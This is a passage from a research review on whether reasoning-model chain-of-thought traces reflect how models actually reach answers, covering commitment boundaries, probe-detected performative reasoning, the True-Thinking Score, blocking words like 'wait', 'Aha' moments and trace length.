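| Qwen3-14B | Other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% |

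The delay is the share of the trace between the boundary and the point where the probe fires. Scalena and colleagues describe a detection as the probe firing within two steps of the boundary. But the detected, early and missed shares add up to roughly 100%, and some of the delays are long, so "detected" seems to include any firing after the boundary. The figures for Gemma 4 are also uncertain, because an appendix lists 95% detection and no misses for its best probe on MATH-500. The probes hit the exact sentence in only 4–27% of MATH-500 traces, so they are better evidence that a model has passed the boundary than of where the boundary was.

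### Whether the later steps are epiphenomenal

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning a by-product with no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

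| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary clearly do more damage, but the comparison is biased toward that result because the model given early errors had no later text that might have corrected them. A fairer test would corrupt the early steps and leave the later ones intact. If the later text had no effect, keeping it would not make any more answers correct.

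The word "epiphenomenal" is also too strong for the second column. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text sometimes affected the answer. Some of these changes may come from the copying that Garcia found, since the later text often repeats the answer and the model could copy an altered version, but that would still be an effect of the text. The forced answers show only that, in these traces, the model could have stopped at the boundary and given the same answer.

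Part of this result follows from the definition of the boundary, which researchers can locate only once they know the final answer. If a check near the end of a trace overturns the answer, the forced answer matches the final one only from that check onwards, so the boundary will normally fall there and the check will count as reasoning before it. The checks left after the boundary are the ones that found nothing to correct. They can still be useful, because they could have caught an error.

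Scalena and colleagues left out traces where the model was already right without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes the boundary easier to measure, but it removes the questions on which a trace is most likely to be unnecessary. The boundary positions therefore describe only problems where the trace helped. The researchers also caution that later tokens may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or supporting a follow-up conversation.

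### Performative reasoning

The traces that Scalena and colleagues left out are close to what Boppana and colleagues set out to find. They call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

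- an attention probe read the activations so far
- a forced answer showed what the model would choose if it stopped
- another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which option the model was going to choose, or answered "N/A" if the text gave no sign

If the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice much earlier than the text monitor can, the model's text lags behind its internal state. On MMLU, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together.

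Boppana and colleagues summarise this as a performativity rate. To calculate it, they plot each method's accuracy against position in the trace, subtract the slope of the monitor's curve from the slope of the probe or forced-answer curve, and average the size of the difference.

| Model and dataset | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
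| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near 0 means that the methods improve at about the same speed, but their accuracy can still differ. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score 0, so readers need the accuracy curves as well as the rate. The monitor was also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which probably accounts for some of its delay. These problems apply to both datasets, though, so they are unlikely to explain the large contrast between them for DeepSeek-R1. Training the probes on MMLU and reusing them on GPQA-Diamond can't fully explain the contrast either, because forced answers need no training and show it too.

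The probe depended on its attention mechanism. On MMLU it predicted R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions, while a linear probe that read one token at a time reached 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about chance. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model does not hold its answer at every token. Linear probes can still succeed at a well-chosen position. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report that a linear probe predicts whether a model will call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an even simpler probe for yes-or-no questions. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, then compares new activations with the resulting direction.

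In one trace, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave its final answer a probability above 90% throughout. In another trace, on a question about Python, the probe's probability for one option rose to 90%, but that option was right only for Python 2. At step 38, R1 noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

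Boppana and colleagues also used the text monitor to label inflection points, which are steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. They write in the abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but inflection points were still about half as frequent in the confident traces as in the others.

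Inflection points did not reliably coincide with changes of confidence inside a trace. Boppana and colleagues looked for them within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's leading option. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and changing the window or the size of the shift altered the results substantially. The link may therefore reflect mostly how hard the question is, since harder questions could both lower confidence and produce more reconsideration without either causing the other at a particular step.

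This fits what Scalena and colleagues found about reasoning markers. They counted sentences with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" among the first three words, and found similar rates before and after the commitment boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after it. So markers may help identify traces in which a model is less certain, but they are poor evidence of when it changes its answer. Preventing the model from writing these words would test their role more directly, but neither study did this.

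If a trace is performative, stopping early should reduce accuracy only slightly. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The abstract reports reductions of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond but doesn't name a threshold, so the figures are not directly comparable.

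### Task difficulty or model family

The two studies disagree about what makes reasoning performative. Boppana and colleagues attribute it mainly to easy questions, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Performativity compares a model's internal state with its text, but the boundary's position is measured as a share of the trace's length. If two models settle on an answer after 300 tokens, and one then writes 200 more tokens while the other writes 1,200, their boundaries fall at 60% and 20%. Gemma 4's boundary could therefore be early as much because the model checks its answer at length as because it settles on one quickly.

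The studies' results also differ partly because they used different questions. Boppana and colleagues compared GPQA-Diamond with MMLU, which includes many questions that R1 could answer almost at once. Scalena and colleagues had no dataset as easy as MMLU, and their exclusions removed the easiest questions from the datasets they used. A narrower range of difficulty is bound to make differences between models look larger.

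Each study provides evidence that question difficulty matters. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was readable earlier in R1 than in its smaller distilled versions, which suggests that the relevant difficulty is how hard a question is for a particular model. In Scalena and colleagues' data, traces with more mid-guesses were longer on three of the four datasets. But the choice of model also matters. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS had a performativity rate of 0.227 and R1 had a rate of 0.012, though their rates were nearly equal on MMLU.

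The difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond may also be the type of question rather than its difficulty, since MMLU questions mostly need recall and GPQA questions mostly need several steps. Garcia's experiments focus on GSM8K problems, which are easy but need calculation, and models settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Those models are smaller, and most are not reasoning models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

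The most plausible reading is that whether a model needs its trace depends on how hard the question is for it and whether it can recall the answer, while how long it keeps writing after the answer forms depends more on its training. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same questions, grouping the questions by how often each model solves them without a trace, and keeping the easy ones in the analysis.

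### The True-Thinking Score

A boundary marks one point in a trace, but an experimenter may want to know how much each step contributes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, propose a True-Thinking Score for this. They alter a step's numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or remove the step if it has no numbers, and force an answer immediately after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is

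TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

where y is the model's final answer after the full trace, s is the step, C is the text before it, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions. P is the probability that the forced answer is y. The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is correct. The second measures whether the step is enough to lead the model to y when the earlier text is unreliable.

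If altering step 3 of Janet's problem lowers the probability of 18 from 0.9 to 0.3 when steps 1 and 2 are intact, and from 0.5 to 0.1 when they are not, the step's score is ½(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. If altering the check in step 4 leaves the probability at 0.99 in intact text and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.09 in altered text, the score is ½(0 + 0.01) = 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. The second difference allows for redundancy, because a check that the model doesn't need in a correct trace may still correct the answer in a faulty one.

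On MATH, a large set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The decorative steps were mixed in with the others, and some were checks.

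These shares probably overstate how much of a trace is dispensable. Zhao and colleagues force the answer right after the step being scored, so the score misses any effect that works through later steps. After step 1 of Janet's problem, for example, a forced answer may be a poor guess whether the text says she uses 7 eggs or 8. Step 1 would then score close to zero, even though step 2 needs the 7. This is a serious concern because Scalena and colleagues found that confidence in their traces tended to stay low until a single jump. Steps before that jump can score low even when they are necessary. This is most likely for intermediate calculations, which made up the largest group of low-scoring steps.

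The score can also be too high. If the earlier numbers are wrong but step 5 still reads "The answer is 18", the model may copy the 18. The step then scores up to 0.5 without containing any reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, and copying may partly explain this. They describe the score as an approximate probe, not a definitive account of the model's reasoning.

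The best support for the score comes from deleting steps. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones. The higher-scoring half was therefore enough to produce the answer, but the model may have needed the deleted steps to write it, since a high-scoring step may contain a result that a deleted step worked out.

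Training a model on shortened traces is a stronger test, because the model then has to write the shorter trace itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a reduction of one third, to 67% of the original length, although the abstract gives it as a 66% reduction. The model could therefore do without many of the steps, at least after some training.

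Zhao and colleagues also steered models with the difference between the average activations of high- and low-scoring steps. When they added this direction to steps with planted errors that the distilled Qwen model had ignored, 55% of its correct answers on AMC competition problems became wrong, compared with 4% for a random direction. The figure was 18% for a distilled Llama model, so the score is related to whether a model uses a step, but more closely in some models than in others.

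### When an early answer is a guess

A final answer that researchers can read early may be a guess that the later steps happen to confirm. On a multiple-choice question, for example, one option may look familiar to the model from the start. If the model then works through the options and finds that this one is right, the early reading will match the final answer, just as it would if the model had settled on its answer at the start and written the steps for show. Researchers therefore can't tell from the match alone whether the model would have changed its answer if its working had supported a different option.

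Traces in which models changed their answers show that this possibility is real. In the Python example, the probe assigned a 90% probability to the wrong option before the model corrected its mistake. Had the question been about Python 2, that early answer would have been correct, and the same careful reading of the question could have looked performative. The mid-guesses that Scalena and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces had an average probability of 0.69, and the model abandoned them too, so high confidence at one point in a trace does not mean that the model has committed to an answer.

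A probe's confidence needs careful interpretation because researchers train the probe to predict the trace's final answer. If a well-calibrated probe gives option B 90%, about nine in ten such traces end with B. A teacher may be able to predict a student's answer just as accurately before the student has started, because the question is easy and the student is good, but the student still has to work it out. Similarly, a probe can predict the answer before the model has worked it out, by recognising a type of question on which the model nearly always reaches the obvious answer.

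A probe can also pick up a word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the next candidate that a model would mention and for its final answer. They used puzzles with several candidates and read the activations just before the model mentioned a wrong one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next mention 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. In the conclusion of the trace, accuracy on the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and reached 86% one token before, so a probe that seems to find a decision there may only have found the next word.

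This does not explain all early readings. Han and colleagues ran an attention probe over the whole trace so far, as Boppana and colleagues had, and could read Qwen3-8B's final answer on MMLU questions before the model had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions. They failed to find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A quarter of the way through that model's traces, their probe was right 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the most common letter. This may be because they used a weaker probe, which covered only 64 tokens at a time.

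Some early states also influence the outcome. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models along the direction that predicted a tool call, they reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace often supported the new decision rather than contradicting it. These reversals are better evidence of an early decision than a probe's accuracy alone, but 7% is a weak effect, and choosing whether to call a tool is simpler than solving a problem.

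To tell whether an early answer is a guess or a commitment, an experimenter has to give the model a chance to change it. The experimenter can insert a correct argument against the answer and see whether the model follows it, or cut the trace and let the model continue many times instead of forcing an answer. If the continuations end with different answers, the model had not yet committed. Boppana and colleagues note that this resampling can take too much compute for very large models and long traces, so they relied on probes and forced answers instead.

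## What reasoning words and the shape of a trace show

Counting reasoning markers is the easiest way to look for reasoning because, unlike forced answers and probes, it needs only the text of the trace. Markers became popular as evidence after DeepSeek-R1's developers described "aha moments", in which the model wrote something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and sometimes went on to a correct answer.

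### Counting markers

Researchers who count reasoning words must first choose which words to count. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a short list in two groups: "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and "okay" mark reflection, while "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however" mark a change of thought. They collected 6,023 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and found an average of 106 markers per response. "Wait" made up 37% of the markers and appeared more than once in 96% of responses.

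These totals need some caution because Ding and colleagues' figures for "wait" are inconsistent if they count the same thing. If 37% of the 106 markers in an average response are "wait", that response contains about 39 of them. But the paper also reports that the 100 responses with the most "waits" contained 492 in total, or about five each.

One marker also makes others more likely. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold over the next 20 tokens. Repeated "waits" in a trace are therefore not independent signs that the model reconsidered.

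Other researchers use longer lists, some with very ordinary words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and took the most frequent words from its traces. Their list of 17 includes "check" and "verify" but also "now", "other" and "any". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, use about 30 words, among them "I", "we", "let" and "using". A count based on that list measures conversational style at least as much as reflection. Even "okay" is a doubtful marker, because distilled R1 models often open a trace with "Okay, so I need to find", before there is anything to reflect on.

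Ding and colleagues found twice as many markers in incorrect responses as in correct ones. Length could explain much of this difference, since wrong responses tend to be longer. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the probability that the model gives to each word immediately after a blank line and averaging it over the trace. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B and R1-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

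| Model | Word | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| R1-32B | "Alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| R1-32B | "Therefore" | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| QwQ-32B | "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| QwQ-32B | "Therefore" | 7.6% | 3.6% |

So length does not explain the whole difference. Question difficulty still might, because the traces come from tests of varying difficulty, including MATH-500 and AIME, and most of the wrong answers probably come from hard questions. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question would control for difficulty.

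Which words are related to errors also depends on how developers trained the model. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the same error-related words in the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of distilled R1. QwQ-32B probably started from the same base model as R1-32B, but "wait" is not among its five strongest error-related words. A threshold chosen for one family of models may therefore not work for another.

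### Preventing the model from writing the words

A count cannot show whether the model needs its markers. To find out, an experimenter can block them. Before each token, the model computes a score z for every token v in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities,

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The experimenter sets the score of each listed token to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number, so its probability becomes zero and the model has to continue with another word. The list has to cover variants such as "Wait" and "WAIT". Wang and colleagues matched every token that contained a listed word, then removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".

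They call this method NoWait. They tested three reasoning models on competition mathematics, with five runs per test and a high limit of 32,768 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with blocking, followed by the change in output length.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, −30% | 73.3% → 71.3%, −16% | 66.7% → 68.0%, −31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, −28% | 70.0% → 69.3%, −26% | 59.3% → 62.7%, −23% |
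| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, −13% | 81.3% → 83.3%, −16% | 66.7% → 64.4%, −14% |

The traces became shorter in every case, while accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a change of two points is three answers out of 150. These results are good evidence that the words are not essential for such problems, but weak evidence that blocking them helps. A prompt meant to skip the trace was much more harmful, cutting QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 40.0%, though with a lower token limit. Blocking the words was also more harmful on questions about images, lowering Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on EMMA-mini, a visual reasoning test, from 34.8% to 27.5%.

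Ding and colleagues blocked their own list in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and got a similar result. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests went from 43.9% to 44.0%, and responses became 31% shorter. But they allowed only 8,192 tokens, and the unblocked responses on AIME already averaged more than 7,200, so many must have been cut off. Shorter responses were more likely to finish, and this gain may have hidden a loss in the quality of the reasoning. The error analysis supports this explanation, since the share of failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%.

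Yu and colleagues compared blocking with a gentler method, which instructs the model to use formal language and avoid the listed words. They tested two distilled R1 models on BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of difficult tasks), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), AIME 2024 and GSM8K. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in percent.

| Model | Condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
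|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Normal | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B | Instruction | 33.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 78.2 |
| 1.5B | Blocking | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| 7B | Normal | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B | Instruction | 61.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 87.7 |
| 7B | Blocking | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |

Yu and colleagues write that suppression improves performance in most settings, but the results on the first attempt are mixed. Suppression helped the larger model on three tests and hurt it on GSM8K, while the smaller model lost a third of its AIME accuracy. The gains are clearer when the model has up to 16 attempts and needs only one success. That measure inflates scores on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions have only a few possible answers and varied guesses will eventually include the right one. The limit of 4,096 tokens also favours any method that makes responses shorter.

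In more informative control conditions, they blocked random words such as "near" and "total", and separately words as frequent as the markers. Blocking random words hurt the larger model more than blocking markers did, leaving it at 61.5% on BIG-Bench Hard and 88.8% on GSM8K.

Hwang and colleagues seem to contradict all this. When they blocked error-related words, average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. Some of the loss may come from blocking words that any English text needs, which would explain at least part of the disagreement. The R1-32B list contains "in" and "if" as well as "wait", "alternatively" and "but". The QwQ-32B list contains "the", "this", "in" and "if", but not "wait".

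### Reflection without the words

If a model's accuracy does not drop when it is prevented from writing "wait", the model does not need the word, but the word may still mark a real event when the model is free to use it. Similarly, a person who says "hmm" before changing their mind could change it silently, but hearing the "hmm" is still informative. Blocking experiments test only whether the word is necessary. Testing whether it is informative requires looking at what usually happens when the model writes it.

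Models still reflect without markers. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort responses by whether the model being tested checked its work after reaching an answer, along the way, or not at all. When they blocked the markers in the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, almost no responses changed from reflective to unreflective. In one blocked response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer.

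The instruction, by contrast, moved many of the same model's GSM8K responses into the unreflective group, and accuracy fell further than under blocking, to 87.7%. This fits the idea that checking matters more than the words that signal it, although the instruction changed the whole style of the response, not only the checking. The instruction also did not reliably remove markers. On MMLU-Pro, the model sometimes used "wait" more often after being told to avoid it.

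Developers can also change the wording through training data. Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, had a language model rewrite reasoning traces, replacing expressions such as "wait" and "maybe" with statements such as "I'm checking" or "I'm correcting myself". They told it to keep every calculation, dead end and correction in its original order. A marker count would fall to almost nothing on such traces even though the reasoning had not changed. Qwen3-8B, trained partly on the rewritten traces, averaged 61.3% on two mathematics competitions, against 60.8% with the standard method. The gain is small, but the result gives no sign that the model needed the usual markers in its training examples.

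### Whether "Aha!" moments help

A change of approach within a trace is more interesting than the presence of a particular word. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether reasoning shifts, points where a trace abandons one strategy for another, improve the answer. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by reinforcement learning and saved checkpoints, copies of each model at different stages of training. They then collected more than a million traces from these checkpoints on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the solver slides vehicles aside to free a car.

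Their formal definition of an "Aha!" moment applies to a question and a checkpoint together. It has three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the question was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces with a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift are more accurate than all traces on that question, by more than δ₃.

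The first two conditions exclude questions the model could already solve and shifts it made routinely. The third requires the shift to be associated with better answers. Even a dramatic-sounding trace cannot satisfy this definition on its own.

To detect shifts in strategy, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro first searched for verbal cues such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had really changed, and they counted doubtful cases as no shift. Its judgments agreed well with the majority view of human raters on MATH-500 (kappa 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models can also change strategy without a verbal cue, and the search misses those shifts, so the reported frequencies are probably too low.

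Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces, but only 1.79% of samples met the formal definition. Some of those may have done so by chance, because the model made only eight attempts at each question under each setting. For example, the third condition holds if the only attempt with a shift happens to be the only correct one. The table compares accuracy with and without a shift.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
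|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report an overall accuracy of 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without one. This gap mostly reflects which task the shifts came from, since about five in six came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The results for each task are more useful, and on crosswords the model was more accurate with a shift than without one.

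In mathematics, part of the gap comes from problem difficulty. For the smallest model, the gap is 18 points overall but about 8 between attempts at the same problem. The remaining 8 points don't prove that shifting does harm, because an attempt that has already gone wrong contains more to reconsider, and the error may have led to the shift. On crosswords, the same adjustment leaves traces with a shift 3 points ahead, a difference that chance could explain.

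The figures for R1 are the least reliable. R1's reported accuracy is about 54%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 79% on the same mathematics test in Ding and colleagues' study, which suggests that the set-up cut off or misread many of R1's answers. In another passage, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro put R1's rate of shifts at no more than 0.25%, far below the 5.0% in the table. Their conclusions are therefore better supported for the smaller models they trained themselves.

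They also asked the model to try again after its first attempt, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. A second attempt with a neutral instruction would show how much of the gain comes from the request to reconsider and how much from trying again. Still, reconsidering can help a model even if its unprompted shifts are usually a bad sign.

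### Trace length and difficulty

Structural cues depend less on vocabulary. The simplest is the length of the trace. A model that works a problem out should write more when the problem requires more steps.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this on mazes, where difficulty has an exact measure. The search algorithm A* finds a shortest path by repeatedly exploring the cell n with the lowest value of

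f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. If the algorithm records each cell that it adds to its list of candidates and each cell that it explores, the length of the record is proportional to the work that the maze requires. Palod and colleagues trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes with such records, so that it would write a record of its own before giving a path.

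On new mazes from the generator used in training, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes from a generator with a different structure, this correlation disappeared. Even on grids with no walls, the simplest task, the model found a valid path on only 5 of 100, and it sometimes wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data more than how hard it is.

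The result shows that trace length can track difficulty without the model adapting to the problem. A trace of 32,000 tokens is less clear evidence about length as a cue, because a model that never reaches an answer has malfunctioned. Comparing only mazes that the model solved would be fairer. The model is also tiny and learned only to imitate search records, whereas large reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers.

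In large models, the length of a trace gives some indication of how difficult the question is. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models write longer traces for harder questions, but that among several attempts at one question, the shorter ones are more often correct. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several AIME 2024 problems, R1's accuracy rises with trace length up to a point and then falls. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests whether models can follow what people believe about each other's beliefs, errors are concentrated among very long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three tests.

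A long trace can therefore mean that the question is hard or that this particular attempt is going badly, and only repeated attempts at the same question can distinguish the two. Neither has to be true, since models often write disproportionately long traces for simple problems, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). NoWait removed up to 31% of the text from mathematics traces with little effect on accuracy, so a good part of the text was not needed to reach the answer. Length is also weak evidence of whether a model recalled its answer, because a model can write at length about an answer it already had.

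### Backtracking, and traces that do not fit their problem

Backtracking, where the text drops a result and resumes from an earlier point, looks like a better cue because it depends on what happens in the trace. To find it, an experimenter splits the trace into steps, notes which earlier results each step uses, and marks where later steps stop using one result and use another in its place. If the trace is in ordinary language, a human reader or a language model has to make these judgments. The experimenter then forces the model to answer just before and just after the backtrack. If the two answers match, the backtrack did not change the model's answer.

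Even a trace with the right structure may have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) also trained small models on mazes and A* search records, but for some models they paired each maze and its correct path with the record of a different maze. These models solved mazes about as well as models trained on the correct records, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid record. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the paths without consistently making the records more valid.

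*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same line of work, reports that accuracy was high when all the training records were correct and when all were swapped, but lower when the two kinds were mixed. This may be because a model can learn either to use the record or to ignore it, and mixed examples make both strategies less reliable.

These swapped traces contain candidate cells, explored cells and returns to earlier positions, as a real search would. A detector that counts such operations would report a thorough search, even though the trace is for a different maze. Structural cues therefore need to be checked against the problem. For the mazes, a program can test whether every cell in the trace exists in the maze and whether A* would have explored it next. For Janet's ducks, a reader can check whether the steps use the 16 eggs, the three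 and four she takes out, and the $2 price.

The experiment does not show that larger models ignore their traces, because Valmeekam and colleagues' models have about half a billion parameters and never learned ordinary language. Swapped records still give a model extra tokens, and so extra computation, which may be all it needs to find a path. In larger models, altering the numbers in a step often changes the answer, so the content plays some role.

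### Whole responses and single steps

The best argument for using markers as evidence is that models write more of them when unsure. Boppana and colleagues found fewer inflection points in traces where the probe was confident throughout. Hwang and colleagues compared the balance between correct-related and error-related words with the confidence models reported in their answers, and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. They also reported a rank correlation of exactly 1.00. Values this high probably come from a few group averages, so the link is likely to be weaker in individual traces.

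In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities that distilled R1 models gave to the words in each sentence. Sentences with "wait" or "Is that possible?" tended to have lower averages than sentences that restated the question. But these averages measure uncertainty about wording. Many different sentences can follow "wait", so each is improbable even if the model has no doubt about its answer.

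Scalena and colleagues found that models keep writing markers at about the same rate after the answer has settled, which is evidence against using markers as a sign of reasoning. Hwang and colleagues found "wait" both before and after the jump in the probability of the correct answer. Before the jump, the model often used the word to try another idea ("Wait, but in this case"), and afterwards to check ("Wait, but let me double-check").

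These findings are compatible because the first is about whole responses and the second is about single steps. Suppose a model writes 20 sentences on an easy question and 20 on a hard one, and settles on its answer after the tenth sentence each time. On the easy question, one sentence begins with a marker before the answer settles and one does after. On the hard question, four do before and four after. Comparing the totals, two and eight, shows which question gave the model more trouble. But half of the markers in each response come after the answer has settled, so a single marker doesn't show whether the model is still deciding.

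The pattern for whole responses also has exceptions. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure roughly doubled the odds of a shift on crosswords but cut them by about 40% in mathematics. They suggest that when the model is very uncertain in mathematics, it wanders without clearly changing strategy. Counts of markers and of real shifts could therefore move in opposite directions on the same traces.

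Single markers may be more informative in some models than in others. Hwang and colleagues compared R1-32B with s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples. The second model wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump, but those in R1-32B were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the correct answer. They suspect that s1.1-32B learned to write the word often without learning when to use it. They also report that "waits" cluster around the jump in R1-32B, but they measured the distance to the nearest one, which will usually be short wherever the word is common. Comparing "wait" with other sentence openings at the same stage of the trace would test the link better.

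### Uses for a marker count

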